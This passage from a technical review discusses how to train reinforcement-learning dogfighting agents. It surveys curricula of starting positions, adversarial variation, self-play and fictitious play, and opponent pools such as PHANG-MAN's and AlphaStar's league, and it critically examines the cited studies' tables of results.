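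3. **Defensive.** The enemy starts behind the agent, which has to survive and reach a neutral position. From there it can use what it learned in the second stage.

Training starts the agent in positions close to a win and then moves the starts further back, so each new stage leads into positions the agent has already trained from. Gorton and colleagues describe air combat studies that gradually reduced the agent's tactical advantage or otherwise made the scenario harder, and report that this made learning more efficient. *Temporal Action Representation Learning for Tactical Resource Control and Subsequent Maneuver Generation* (2026) uses a curriculum that starts with the agent in pursuit and without weapons, then moves towards neutral starts while adding weapons and defensive countermeasures.

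The trainer also has to decide when to move to the next stage. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) describes ten stages, the first with a close, slow target. The team tested the policy every 1,000 episodes and advanced once it intercepted the target 75 per cent of the time. The last stage had an impossible threshold of 101 per cent, so training continued until the time budget ran out. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Massively Parallel Simulation for Low-Thrust Multi-Revolution Rendezvous* (2026), a study of spacecraft, used a threshold of 90 per cent.

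A fixed threshold like this works only if the policy can beat its opponent that often. In self-play between equal aircraft, the average win rate from neutral starts can't exceed 50 per cent, however good the policy becomes, so a 75 per cent threshold would keep the curriculum in its second stage forever. Defensive starts would need an even lower threshold.

Several comparisons outside dogfighting suggest that raising the difficulty gradually helps. In *A Scalable Reinforcement Learning Approach for Attack Allocation* (2022), on battles between swarms, training on all starting scenarios at once reduced performance. The team instead began with a larger force than the enemy's, added harder scenarios one at a time and reduced the force towards equal numbers. The spacecraft policy did clearly worse without its curriculum, taking much longer and staying off target for most of the transfer. For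 a quadrotor drone, *Simultaneous learning of state-to-state minimum-time planning and control* (2025) calls a 40-metre range of starting positions essential for generalising but extremely hard to learn from directly. That team raised the difficulty in stages but drew the heading from the full circle throughout, so not every variable needed to start with a narrow range.

On the other hand, *Learning to Fly* (2026) compared direct training with three curricula for a drone that keeps a target in view. With equal training budgets and five random seeds, all four reached similar final performance, and direct training kept the target best centred. Its curricula concerned vision and flight dynamics, not starting positions. These results are compatible with the earlier findings if a curriculum helps mainly when an untrained agent would otherwise get almost no useful reward, and helps less when direct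 training already works.

### Choosing the next starts automatically

Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning*, automated the backwards order. Their method needs only one state in which the task is already solved, such as a ring at the bottom of a peg. It then repeats the following steps:

1. Take short runs of up to 50 random actions from the current starts, collect the states along the way until there are 10,000, and draw 200 of them as new starts.
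2. Add 100 starts from earlier rounds.
3. Train the policy from these 300 starts and record how often it succeeds from each.
4. Keep the starts with a success rate between 10 and 90 per cent, and expand from those in the next round.

The band in step 4 roughly marks the starts from which the policy can still improve. Below 10 per cent, the policy rarely gets a reward, and above 90 per cent it has little left to learn. Learning was slower when the team expanded from all the starts instead of only those in the band.

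Training from uniformly random starts did much worse than the reverse curriculum, which learned to succeed from a wide range of distant starts. A simulated robot arm trained from uniform starts succeeded from about 10 per cent of them when placing a ring on a peg and about 2 per cent when turning a key in a lock. In the sets of possible starts, the ring was already on the peg in 14 per cent of cases and the key already in the keyhole in 22 per cent. Uniform training therefore failed even from some positions where most of the task was already done.

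To use this method for a dogfight, a trainer could begin with the enemy already in the agent's gun zone. But the method assumes that random actions can lead from the solved state to every start and back. An aircraft that has hit the ground can't return, and random stick movements would take a long time to produce a well-developed defensive position. The success rates also depend on the enemy's behaviour, so a change of opponent makes the old rates misleading.

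Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2021) point out in *Parallelized Reverse Curriculum Generation* that automatically generated starting positions may also be biased, which leads to overfitting or slows the expansion to new starts. They trained several actor-critic pairs in parallel and periodically swapped the critics, which improved both performance and convergence.

### Keeping the early lessons

A policy can forget what it learned in early stages when training moves on to harder ones. Suppose ρ now contains only defensive starts and the agent loses most of these fights before it can gain the advantage. It then gets almost no practice at attacking. The same network weights control both skills, so updates that improve its escapes can damage its aim, and the worse aim barely lowers J.

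Soft actor-critic learns repeatedly from a store of past experience, but this gives limited protection against forgetting earlier stages. Lockheed's store held 5 million steps, enough for only about 333 fights that ran to the time limit. A training run took tens of thousands of fights, so experience from an early stage would eventually drop out of the store.

The usual remedy for forgetting is to keep mixing old starts into training. In the method of Florensa and colleagues, old starts made up a third of each round, and the swarm study added new scenarios to the old ones instead of replacing them. Repeating familiar starts leaves less training time for new ones. The interception study began each new stage with its best policy so far instead of its latest one, which protects against a bad update at the end of a stage but not against forgetting during the next.

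### Random variation or an adversary?

A trainer can draw variations at random or let them be chosen by an adversary, a second policy rewarded for the learner's failures. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (Marquis, Wilhelm and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods for a small aircraft that had to follow a path in strong wind. The study varied the aerodynamics rather than the starting positions. During flight, either random noise or an adversary changed the coefficients that determine the forces on the aircraft, with the same limits on how much and how fast they could change.

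The team trained four policies under each condition and tested each one in 1,000 flights. The table gives the averages.

| Variation in training | Iterations | Mean path error (m) | Maximum path error (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 100 | 4.76 | 8.50 |
| Random | 500 | 4.94 | 8.81 |
| Adversarial | 100 | 5.83 | 10.85 |
| Adversarial | 500 | 4.21 | 6.46 |

Adversarial training was worst after 100 iterations and best after 500. The adversary seems to have made the task too hard for a beginner, as a very broad ρ did, but the policies that trained for longer benefited. Adversarial training used about twice as much simulation per iteration, because both sides collected flights. The extra simulation probably doesn't explain its advantage, since random training did not become more accurate between 100 and 500 iterations.

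The test favoured adversarial training, however, because an adversary also chose the disturbances in the test flights. The team had trained this adversary against a separate, conventional controller, but the comparison still doesn't show which kind of training is better under ordinary random variation. Marquis and colleagues warn against generalising from their setup.

An adversary that chose starting positions would need tighter limits. If it earned reward whenever the learner lost, it would put the enemy directly behind the learner at close range in every fight. The learner would lose whatever it did and learn nothing.

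Regret avoids this problem. It is the difference between the best score any policy could get in a situation and the learner's score. Suppose the learner wins 3 per cent of fights from a hopeless start where the best policy would win 5 per cent. Its regret is only 0.02, although it nearly always loses. If it wins half its fights from a neutral start where the best policy would win 80 per cent, its regret is 0.30, so the neutral start is the better one to practise. The best possible score is unknown in practice, so training methods have to estimate it.

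### The same enemy from more directions

Varied starts leave the opponent's habits unchanged, however a trainer chooses them, so they did not stop Han and colleagues' agent from exploiting its opponent's height rule. *ARBoids* (2025), a study of boats that defend a target, shows that varying the opponent can help. Defenders trained against attackers of one fixed agility did much worse when the agility changed, but a curriculum that varied the agility prevented most of that drop.

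Varying the starting positions and the opponents separately can miss the hardest fights. *MAESTRO* (Samvelyan, Khan and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a made-up table of regrets for three opponents in four environments. An environment is everything about the game that the trainer can set, including the starting positions.

| Opponent | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 | Environment 4 | Average |
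|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.325 |
| **B** | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.325 |
| **C** | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.35 |

Environment 3 has the highest average regret, at 0.4, and C is the opponent with the highest average. Choosing the environment and opponent separately by these averages selects the fight against C in environment 3, which has a regret of 0.4. This misses the most useful fight, against A in environment 1, which has a regret of 0.6. In air combat, a low start might be easy against most enemies but very hard against one that attacks from above.

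MAESTRO therefore chooses the opponent and the environment together. It stores frozen earlier versions of the learner as opponents and keeps a separate list of high-regret environments for each. In every episode it favours the opponent whose list contains the highest-regret environment, but gives each of the others a minimum chance of being picked. It then either trains the learner in an environment from that opponent's list or tries a new random environment. It uses the new environment only to estimate regret, and adds it to the list if the estimate is high enough. Separate lists keep the estimates meaningful because each stored opponent no longer changes.

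Samvelyan and colleagues tested MAESTRO in laser tag and a two-car racing game. The laser tag training levels varied in size, walls, and the agents' starting positions and directions. They compared MAESTRO with six combinations of existing methods for choosing environments and opponents. On 13 laser tag levels and 21 racetracks that none of these methods' agents had trained on, MAESTRO's agents did best overall against those of the other methods. On average, they also beat specialists that had trained only on the test level or track for the same number of updates.

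These results support varying environments and opponents together, but they don't show how much the starting positions contributed, because the walls and level sizes changed too. If MAESTRO's training reaches an equilibrium, the learner's policy is guaranteed to be a best response to the hardest mixture of environments and opponents, but Samvelyan and colleagues leave open when training reaches one. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) notes that if the environment never changes, MAESTRO only chooses among stored opponents. These are all earlier versions of the learner, so it never trains against a tactic that none of them used.

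## Does playing against oneself, or one's earlier versions, remove the weakness?

Self-play removes some weaknesses, because an opponent that learns will exploit gaps that a scripted opponent never exploits. But a learner that trains only against its own latest version can cycle through the same strategies instead of improving. Training against the whole history of earlier versions provably fixes this in simple games, but the proof depends on conditions that air combat training doesn't meet.

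### A curriculum that nobody designs

In self-play against the latest version, the trainer copies the learner's network into the enemy aircraft. The trainer usually freezes this copy for a while, so that the learner faces a fixed opponent, and then replaces it with a newer one.

The enemy therefore improves along with the learner. *TerraZero* (2026), a driving simulator, relies on the same effect. As the policy improves, so does the traffic around it, and the situations become harder without anyone designing them. Bansal and colleagues call this a natural curriculum, since an opponent of equal skill is never impossible or trivial to beat. Once two equally matched pilots can hit each other, almost every batch of fights contains both wins and losses.

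Self-play doesn't help much at the start of training. Two untrained pilots are equally skilled, but neither can aim, so their fights end in crashes or draws. Bansal and colleagues had the same trouble with simulated wrestlers and runners that couldn't yet stand. They rewarded basic movement for the first 10 to 15 per cent of training and phased this reward out until only winning counted. Agents that kept the movement reward throughout lost clearly to agents whose reward was phased out. In a sumo game, the agents that kept it learned little more than to stand up and walk to the middle of the ring.

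The two sides can also become unequal in skill if each has its own network. When Bansal and colleagues trained two four-legged robots against each other's latest version in a race to opposite goals, one got ahead early and the other never recovered.

### Going round in circles

In the three-tactic game, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 90 per cent of the time. Suppose the learner starts with A, and each new version is the best response to the one before. The best response to A is C, to C is B, and to B is A, so the learner cycles through A, C and B without end.

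The fourth version is the same as the first, and every version has an exploitability of 0.4. A chart of each version's win rate against its predecessor would still look like steady progress, because each version wins nine times in ten.

The learner can also forget how to beat A. While its opponent plays C, no training fight includes A, so the learner may have to relearn this when A returns.

Real learners change gradually instead of jumping from one tactic to the next, so the circling is harder to see. In long training runs, Bansal and colleagues saw win rates swing up and down as the agents adapted to each other. *Energy as a Concealable State in Adversarial UAV Patrolling* (2026), which studies a drone guarding an area against an attacker, reports that two learners cycled instead of converging when each responded to the other's current policy. *AgilePE* reports "strategy collapse" when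 latest-version self-play was repeated with several random seeds.

Cycles don't arise in every contest. If skill alone decides the outcome, a version that beats the latest one also beats all the earlier ones, so training against the latest version works well. Air combat probably depends partly on skill and partly on how the two sides' strategies match up. A pilot who can't hold an aim loses to everyone who can, but none of the Lockheed team's three low-level policies dominated the other two. Self-play should therefore help most early in training, with cycles becoming a danger once the policy has the basic skills.

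### Responding to the whole history

Fictitious play makes each new version a best response to the average of all earlier versions, not just the latest. In the general form, each player responds to the other's past choices. In the three-tactic game, if both players start with A, their histories are identical, so one list of past choices is enough for both.

The table covers the first seven rounds. The middle columns show how often each tactic would win against an opponent drawn at random from the earlier choices. When two tactics tie, the player switches to the new one.

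| Round | Earlier choices | A wins | B wins | C wins | New choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | – | – | – | A |
| 2 | A | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.90 | C |
| 3 | A, C | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 | C |
| 4 | A, C, C | 0.23 | 0.63 | 0.63 | B |
| 5 | A, C, C, B | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 | B |
| 6 | A, C, C, B, B | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.42 | B |
| 7 | A, C, C, B, B, B | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.37 | A |

The player still cycles through the tactics in the same order, from now on in runs of three. But a mixture that picks one of the first n choices at random has an exploitability of exactly 0.4/n, which is 0.4 after one round, 0.067 after six and 0.004 after a hundred. How fast the exploitability falls depends on how ties are settled. If the player keeps the old tactic in a tie, the runs grow longer (one A, three Cs, six Bs, nine As), and the exploitability after 19 rounds is 0.084 instead of 0.021.

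The player's latest choice never stops changing. In round 6, B wins 58 per cent of the time against the mixture of earlier choices, but an opponent that always plays A beats B nine times in ten. The player benefits from fictitious play only if it keeps all its earlier versions and picks one at random for each fight.

In fictitious play, each side repeatedly chooses a best response to the opponent's average past play. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that, in every two-player zero-sum game with a finite number of strategies, the exploitability of each side's average play falls to zero as the rounds go on. Her theorem applies only to the average, so the latest strategy may still be exploitable.

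In this game, a trainer could get the same result by running latest-version self-play and averaging over the cycle, because A, C and B each take up a third of the cycle, which happens to be the equilibrium. If A still beat B 90 per cent of the time, but B beat C and C beat A only 60 per cent, the equilibrium would be to play C two-thirds of the time and A and B a sixth each. Each tactic would still take up a third of the cycle, and an opponent that always played A would beat that equal mixture 60 per cent of the time. Fictitious play would approach the correct proportions.

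### Where deep learning departs from the theorem

The theorem assumes an exact best response in every round. Reinforcement learning finds only an approximate one and may miss a good tactic. If no earlier version has discovered the attack from below, later versions won't learn to defend against it.

It also assumes a finite list of strategies and an unlimited number of rounds. A neural network that controls an aircraft with continuous movements can represent far too many policies to list. If each version took a month to train, as the Lockheed policies could, a hundred rounds in sequence would take over eight years. Shaped rewards are another difficulty because they usually make the game no longer zero-sum.

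Teams often present the latest network as their final result, although the theorem covers only the average of the versions. That average has to be taken over whole policies, with one chosen for each fight. Averaging the versions' control inputs would not help, since the average of a hard left turn and a hard right turn is straight flight.

Neural fictitious self-play, the method used in *Energy as a Concealable State in Adversarial UAV Patrolling*, approximates this average without storing every version. Each agent has two networks. One learns a best response by reinforcement learning. The other learns to imitate the actions the first has taken since training began, using a sample in which early and late actions are equally likely to appear. During training, the agent acts on the best-response network with a set probability and on the imitating network the rest of the time. The study reports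 the imitating network as its approximate equilibrium policy. The method is still based on the theorem, but errors in the best responses or the imitation carry over into the result.

Most self-play projects take the simpler approach of periodically saving a copy of the learner, drawing training opponents from the saved copies, and using the latest version as the final policy.

### How far back should the opponents go?

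Bansal and colleagues tested this in simulated sumo, where each agent tries to knock the other over or push it out of the ring. At training iteration v, they drew the opponent at random from the versions between iterations δv and v. The learner faced only the latest version with δ = 1, the newer half of its history with δ = 0.5, and its whole history with δ = 0.

They trained agents with four values of δ, using a two-legged humanoid body and a four-legged "ant". They then matched agents with equal amounts of training, using 30 snapshots taken 100 iterations apart and 800 fights for each win rate. The table gives each agent's average result against the other three with the same body. The remaining fights were draws.

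| Training opponents | Humanoid won | Humanoid lost | Ant won | Ant lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest version (δ = 1) | 25% | 53% | 34% | 41% |
| Newest fifth (δ = 0.8) | 40% | 40% | 36% | 42% |
| Newer half (δ = 0.5) | 63% | 17% | 36% | 41% |
| Whole history (δ = 0) | 35% | 54% | 50% | 32% |

For the humanoid, training against the newer half of past versions worked by far the best. The resulting agent beat the one trained against only the latest version 59 per cent of the time and lost 13 per cent. Training against all past versions removed most of this benefit, and that agent lost about as often overall as the one trained against only the latest version. For the ant, training against all past versions worked best, and the other three settings gave nearly the same results as each other.

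Bansal and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the earliest versions. An untrained humanoid falls over within a few steps, so an opponent learns almost nothing from fighting it, while an untrained ant moving at random in a small ring is still an obstacle. If so, early air combat policies are probably more like the humanoid, since an aircraft that flies into the ground on its own gives its opponent little practice.

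The experiment supports using earlier versions, but the best range depends on the task. Bansal and colleagues don't report how much the results varied between training runs, so the small differences in the table may be due to chance. They also tested the four agents only against each other. An agent that beats the other three could still have a weakness that none of them had learned to exploit.

Other teams use different mixtures. *FootsiesGym* (2026), a benchmark based on a two-player fighting game, includes a method that plays 80 per cent of its games against the current policy and the rest against stored ones. *AgilePE* drew evenly from its stored versions after the collapse, and its later pursuers could then track a wider range of earlier evaders. But *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* points out that drawing evenly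 wastes agents' time on opponents that are too weak or too strong to teach them much, which is the main reason for weighting the draw.

### Self-play in air combat

In *Reinforcement Learning Based Self-play and State Stacking Techniques for Noisy Air Combat*, Tasbas, Sahin and Ure (2023) trained agents by self-play against their latest version in a simple two-dimensional dogfight. At each step, an aircraft can change its heading by 10°, change its speed slightly, do both, or do neither. It wins by getting close behind the enemy with its nose pointed roughly at the enemy. The agents see the enemy's position and heading with random errors, as they would with imperfect sensors.

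The learner trained against a frozen copy of itself, which the team replaced every 50,000 steps. Since a fight lasts at most 200 steps, the learner had at least 250 fights against each copy. The team also varied how well the copy flew by making it take a random action, instead of following its policy, with probability λ. After training, each agent fought 1,000 times, from random starts, against an agent that had trained without self-play and that none of them had faced before.

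| λ | Wins | Losses | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 726 | 99 | 175 |
| 0.2 | 753 | 102 | 145 |
| 0.5 | 758 | 109 | 133 |
| 0.9 | 574 | 309 | 117 |

All four agents won far more often than they lost. Tasbas and colleagues conclude that agents did better if their training enemy acted less randomly, but only the last row shows this clearly. The first three rows differ by little more than chance would produce in 1,000 fights. At λ = 0.9, where losses tripled, the enemy acted at random nine times out of ten, much like the random opponent from which agents learn so little defence. At λ = 0.5, random left and right turns would largely have cancelled out, so the enemy could still pursue, but less sharply.

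All of this evidence comes from tests against one opponent. Tasbas and colleagues don't say whom that opponent had trained against, so it may have been easy to beat. They also didn't test the final agents against earlier versions of themselves, a test that could have revealed cycling.

*A Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for 6-DOF UCAV Air-to-Air Combat*, by Chai and colleagues, used fictitious self-play in a more realistic simulation of two F-16s. Each aircraft has a missile cone extending 3 km from its nose and can shoot down an enemy that stays inside it. An aircraft gains 100 points for a win and loses 100 for being shot down or leaving the permitted altitudes, with no shaped rewards for tactics.

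The pool began with one opponent, which flew straight and level. Chai and colleagues trained a policy against it until the average reward stopped rising, then added that policy to the pool. They trained a new policy from scratch against opponents drawn evenly from the pool, and repeated this until they had three generations. The table gives each generation's win rate over 64 fights against each opponent it had trained against.

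| | Straight and level | Generation 1 | Generation 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Generation 1** | 85.9% | – | – |
| **Generation 2** | 95.3% | 87.5% | – |
| **Generation 3** | 93.8% | 78.1% | 84.4% |

Each generation beat all its predecessors. The third generation did somewhat worse against the first than the second had. Chai and colleagues explain that a policy trained on the whole pool may win less often against one member while doing better overall. With 64 fights per pairing, the difference could also be due to chance.

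These results can't show whether the averaging helped. Chai and colleagues use generation 1 as their comparison without self-play, but it had trained only against an aircraft that never turned. Almost any competent opponent would have prepared it better, including the latest version alone, which they didn't try. The results also depended a great deal on the flight controller that carried out the policy's commands. When they replaced their learned controller with a conventional one, generation 3 won only 50 per cent of its fights against generation 1.

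Wins over predecessors also don't show that a policy is hard to exploit, as round 6 of fictitious play illustrates. Generation 3 flew very aggressively and tried to point its nose at the enemy as fast as possible. Chai and colleagues describe fights between two copies of it, and in several of them both aircraft were destroyed. A more patient enemy might have been able to exploit this aggression.

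Neither team measured exploitability, although training one more challenger against the frozen final policy would have given a lower bound.

*Improving Maneuver Strategy in Air Combat by Alternate Freeze Games* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2020) studied a pursuit at fixed speed and altitude. The two sides took turns learning, with the other frozen. The team added a league to avoid the "red queen effect", in which both sides keep adapting but neither gets better overall. The agent selected by the league won more than 44 per cent of its fights against all the opponents, but still lost about a quarter. These averages don't show whether it lost mostly to a few opponents.

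### The best case for plain self-play

The most impressive recent result for self-play without a pool comes from simulated driving. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a single network, without human driving data, to control every car, truck, cyclist and pedestrian in a simulated town, up to 150 at once. A full training run covered 1.6 billion km and took under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors.

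Although the same network controlled everyone, the drivers behaved very differently because the team built in several kinds of variation:

- Each driver had its own randomly chosen weights for the parts of the reward, such as avoiding collisions, staying in lane and stopping at red lights. Some drove cautiously, others tended to run red lights, and a few would drive against the traffic.
- Vehicles differed in type, size and handling.
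- The simulator randomly stretched, sheared and mirrored its eight maps, and drivers started at random places on them.
- Random errors affected what the drivers observed and how their vehicles moved.

The network received the settings of the driver it was controlling but not those of the others, so it had to cope with drivers with unknown aims. In effect, σ covered a wide range of behaviour even though it contained only one network.

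The team then tested the policy on three driving benchmarks without any further training. The other vehicles followed hand-written driving rules that were not used in training. On each benchmark, the policy beat the best earlier system, a specialist built for that benchmark. On one of them, it had collisions in 187 of 44,097 scenarios, and the team judged only five of these to be both avoidable and the policy's fault.

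A more striking figure, over 3 million km between incidents, is weaker evidence of robustness because all the other vehicles in that test used the same network, with settings that put safety first, and the team had reduced the random disturbances. The test mainly shows that copies of one network drive safely around each other when they are set to be cautious.

Self-play's contribution to this success is less clear. *CaRL* (2025) trained a driver without self-play and scored 93.1 on one of the same benchmarks, compared with 93.8 for the self-play policy. It used a thousandth of the driving experience but a similar amount of computing overall, because its simulator was slower. *DriveZero* (2026) compared the two approaches in one simulator. Letting the learner's policy also control up to ten other vehicles gave no consistent advantage on six tests, even with twice as many training updates.

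Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained two policies in a similar way on a map of Tartu, Estonia, with much worse results. The policies had driving scores of 30 and 29 on one benchmark, against 93 for the original. They used networks a tenth of the size and far less driving experience, and unlike the original team's, they were not trained on the benchmark's maps, so this was not a strict replication.

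Of Sisask and colleagues' two policies, the one better at avoiding collisions hit other vehicles about as rarely as the original did, but it lost most of its points by leaving the route and breaking traffic rules. In about 16 per cent of the red-light violations they inspected, it drove around the stop line through the oncoming lane, where the simulator gave no penalty. Self-play had taught the policy to deal with other drivers, but could not correct a flaw in the reward that all the copies shared. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) also found that its policies generalised fairly well to unfamiliar scenes but still crashed about once every 30 minutes.

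Driving is also an easier case for self-play than a dogfight. Drivers mostly want to avoid each other, and none is rewarded for making another fail, so there is much less pressure towards the endless countermoves of the three-tactic game. The main worry in driving is coordination with people. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that self-play drivers may develop habits that people don't expect and then fail to coordinate with them, and *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) adds a little human data to the training. In a dogfight, an unusual habit does harm only once an enemy learns to exploit it.

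Air combat researchers could still borrow the hidden variation by giving each copy of the policy a different aircraft and different reward weights, and hiding these settings from the enemy. One copy might then attack recklessly while another avoids losing altitude. The learner would face many styles of flying without a stored pool of opponents, but it would meet only the tactics that those settings encourage.

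## How should a pool of opponents be built and sampled?

Training against a pool of opponents helps a policy handle unfamiliar tactics if the pool's members fight differently from one another and the policy keeps facing opponents it still loses to. These two conditions matter more than the pool's size. It is still unclear whether a pool works better than plain self-play tuned with equal care.

### Who enters, who plays and who leaves

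The trainer has to decide which policies to add to the pool, how often the learner faces each one, and which ones to remove. For instance, in a dogfight experiment, Chai and colleagues added a policy when its reward stopped rising, drew opponents evenly, and never removed any.

A bad rule for removing policies can undo the benefit of having a pool. In the earlier three-tactic game, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each nine times in ten. Suppose the pool has room for three policies, and each new policy is the best response to an even mixture of them and replaces the oldest. When the pool holds A, C and C, the learner adds B and removes A, the oldest policy. The pool then goes from C, C, B to C, B, B and on to B, B, A. It keeps rotating this way and never holds all three tactics at once. If B had replaced one of the two Cs instead, the pool would have held all three.

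Many projects avoid this problem by never deleting opponents from the pool. Storing a network takes few resources compared with training one, so they can keep outdated opponents and sample them less often.

### Favouring the opponents that still win

Prioritised fictitious self-play draws stored opponents according to how badly the learner does against them. If the learner wins a share x of its games against opponent j, a common version of the rule picks that opponent with probability

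$$\sigma_j = \frac{(1-x_j)^2}{\sum_k (1-x_k)^2}.$$

Suppose the learner beats three opponents 90, 60 and 30 per cent of the time. Their weights are 0.01, 0.16 and 0.49, so the learner plays them in about 1.5, 24 and 74 per cent of its games, respectively.

Losses to a single opponent have little effect on the training objective J, and the squared weight helps correct this. If a policy always beats 99 opponents and always loses to one more, the squared weight gives that one opponent every game. But the other 99 then have a weight of zero, and the learner could forget how to beat them without their weights changing, because it no longer plays them. Giving each opponent a minimum probability of being sampled prevents this.

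The rule also gives an opponent that wins every fight four times the weight of an evenly matched one, even if the learner is too weak to learn anything from losing to it. A weight of x(1 − x) would favour even matches instead, giving the three opponents above 17, 44 and 39 per cent of the games. That seems better for a beginner, while the squared weight suits a learner that can already win some fights against every opponent.

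### The pursuer that couldn't catch a hovering drone

Two studies with overlapping teams trained drones to catch other drones in a net, first without a pool and then with one. In *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, one pursuer and one evader each trained only against the other's latest version. The team then ran 10,000 ten-second episodes for each pairing. In a 40-metre-wide arena, the learned pursuer caught the learned evader in 66.5 per cent of episodes, while a simple script that flies straight at its target caught it in 24.6 per cent. Against a hovering drone, the script succeeded every time, but the learned pursuer succeeded in only 20.7 per cent of episodes. It rarely crashed and usually ran out of time.

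The team attributes this to overfitting, because the evader always tried to escape during training. The learned pursuer caught 90.7 per cent of hovering drones in a smaller arena, where the walls probably forced the evader to slow down more often.

The team also suggests that the pair was approaching a Nash equilibrium, because both learning curves levelled off. The hovering test contradicts this if success is measured by captures. At an equilibrium, the evader could not gain by changing only its own policy, but this evader could have cut its chance of capture from 66.5 to 20.7 per cent by hovering.

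The second study, *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trains three pursuers against one evader and gives each side its own pool. A learner plays half its episodes against the latest opponent and half against stored opponents sampled by the squared weight. When the learner's score against the whole opposing pool passes a threshold, a frozen copy of it joins its side's pool and the other side starts training. The study describes no rule for removing members from a pool.

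In this study, x is a score rather than a win rate. The pursuers get 0 if they crash or the evader escapes, 1 if the evader crashes, and 1 − t/τ if they catch it at time t, where τ is the time limit. If they always catch a particular evader but need nine of the ten seconds to do it, x is 0.1 and that evader gets a high weight. An evader that keeps crashing on its own gets a low weight.

The team compared these pursuers with two other groups, one trained only against a scripted evader and one trained only against the latest learned evader. The table gives the percentage of 10,000 episodes in which each group caught each evader.

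| Pursuers trained against | Scripted evader | Evader trained against a script | Evader trained against the latest pursuers | Evader trained against a pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Script | 65.2 | 43.9 | 23.0 | 3.5 |
| Latest opponent | 69.3 | 62.5 | 50.9 | 22.5 |
| Pool | 88.1 | 91.3 | 93.3 | 88.4 |

The pool-trained pursuers had never trained against the evader in the third column, yet they caught it far more often than the pursuers that had trained with it. In the first column, the pursuers that trained against the scripted evader were the worst of the three at catching it. They should have been the best, so their training can't have found a best response.

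These differences are large, but the study doesn't report how much they vary between training runs. It also doesn't test drawing evenly from the pool, so the gain may come from keeping old opponents rather than from the squared weight. The team didn't repeat the hovering test. A pool might well help there, because the drones in the first study learned to hover before they learned to chase and escape, and a pool could preserve some of those early evaders.

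### PHANG-MAN's thirty opponents

Pope and colleagues assembled thirty training opponents for PHANG-MAN, Lockheed Martin's dogfighting agent, in stages, starting with easy scripted enemies. Once the agent was winning more than half its fights, they added its own earlier versions, its individual low-level policies, and agents that imitated rival teams. Imitating rivals makes sense in a contest where the finalists have already met in practice matches, but an air force would know much less about its enemy.

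After the agent had fought every opponent 100 times and was again winning more than half its fights overall, the team chose opponents in proportion to "the win/loss ratio" of the last 100 fights against each. The team doesn't say whose ratio this is, but it must be the opponent's, because they report that the rule produced more fights against challenging enemies. Using the agent's own ratio would have selected the easiest enemies most often.

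It is also unclear whether "ratio" means wins divided by losses or the share of fights won. In the earlier example, with no draws or limits, wins divided by losses would give the three opponents 3.6, 21 and 75 per cent of the fights, close to the result of the squared weight. The share of fights won would give a more even split of 8, 33 and 58 per cent.

The team kept each opponent's sampling probability between 0.2 and 11.7 per cent. The upper limit prevented any single opponent from dominating training. The lower limit kept easy opponents in the pool, but an opponent at 0.2 per cent comes up only once in 500 fights on average. Replacing its record of 100 results would take about 50,000 fights, and one of the team's training runs lasted tens of thousands of fights in total. If the agent forgot how to beat such an opponent, the sampling rule would be slow to respond.

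Pope and colleagues call the choice of opponents critical but report no run without it, so its contribution is unknown. Heron Systems, the company that won the AlphaDogfight Trials, trained its agent in a league of over 100 agents. Little is public about how it built and sampled that league, so its win doesn't show whether the number of agents mattered.

### AlphaStar's league

A league trains some of its members to find weaknesses that the learner's earlier versions never exploited. The best-known league comes from AlphaStar, a program for the computer game StarCraft II. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describe three kinds of member:

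- Main agents are the ones the team wants to use in the end. They play against themselves and against stored players from the whole league, with more games against those that beat them.
- Main exploiters play only against the current main agents and look for ways to beat them.
- League exploiters play against stored players from the whole league and look for weaknesses that its members share.

The team regularly adds frozen copies of all these agents to the league, and periodically resets the exploiters to their starting network so that they look for new lines of attack. A brittle exploiter can still be useful. In air combat, it might discover an attack from below that fails against most enemies but works against the current main agent, which would then have to learn a defence.

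The full league had three main agents, three main exploiters and six league exploiters. They trained for 44 days and produced almost 900 stored players. The final agents ranked above 99.8 per cent of rated human players.

Vinyals and colleagues also tested parts of the method in a smaller setup with one map and one match-up. They rated the agents on the Elo scale, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64 per cent of games. The ratings without exploiters were as follows.

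| Training opponents | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Half latest version, half prioritised draw from the past | 1540 |
| Latest version only | 1519 |
| Prioritised draw only | 1273 |
| Even draw from the past | 1143 |

Plain self-play did almost as well as the mixed method, but it forgot more. The team measured forgetting by each agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training. This was 46 per cent for plain self-play and about 70 per cent for the other three methods. Drawing opponents evenly from the past reduced forgetting but led to much weaker play, at least with this amount of training. Air combat projects that draw evenly from their pools risk the same result. The finding also supports the drone study's decision to reserve half its episodes for the latest opponent.

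Adding main exploiters raised the main agents' rating from 1540 to 1693, and then adding league exploiters raised it to 1824. The total gain of 284 points corresponds to winning about 84 per cent of games. The comparison may overstate the exploiters' benefit, because each additional agent also needs its own training.

AlphaStar's league also got much of its variety from human play. Every agent started by imitating recorded human games, and some earned rewards for following a particular human strategy. Vinyals and colleagues doubt that self-play with simple random exploration would have discovered such strategies, which take thousands of precise steps. An air combat league would need recorded fights, or scripts for different flying styles, to get a similar start.

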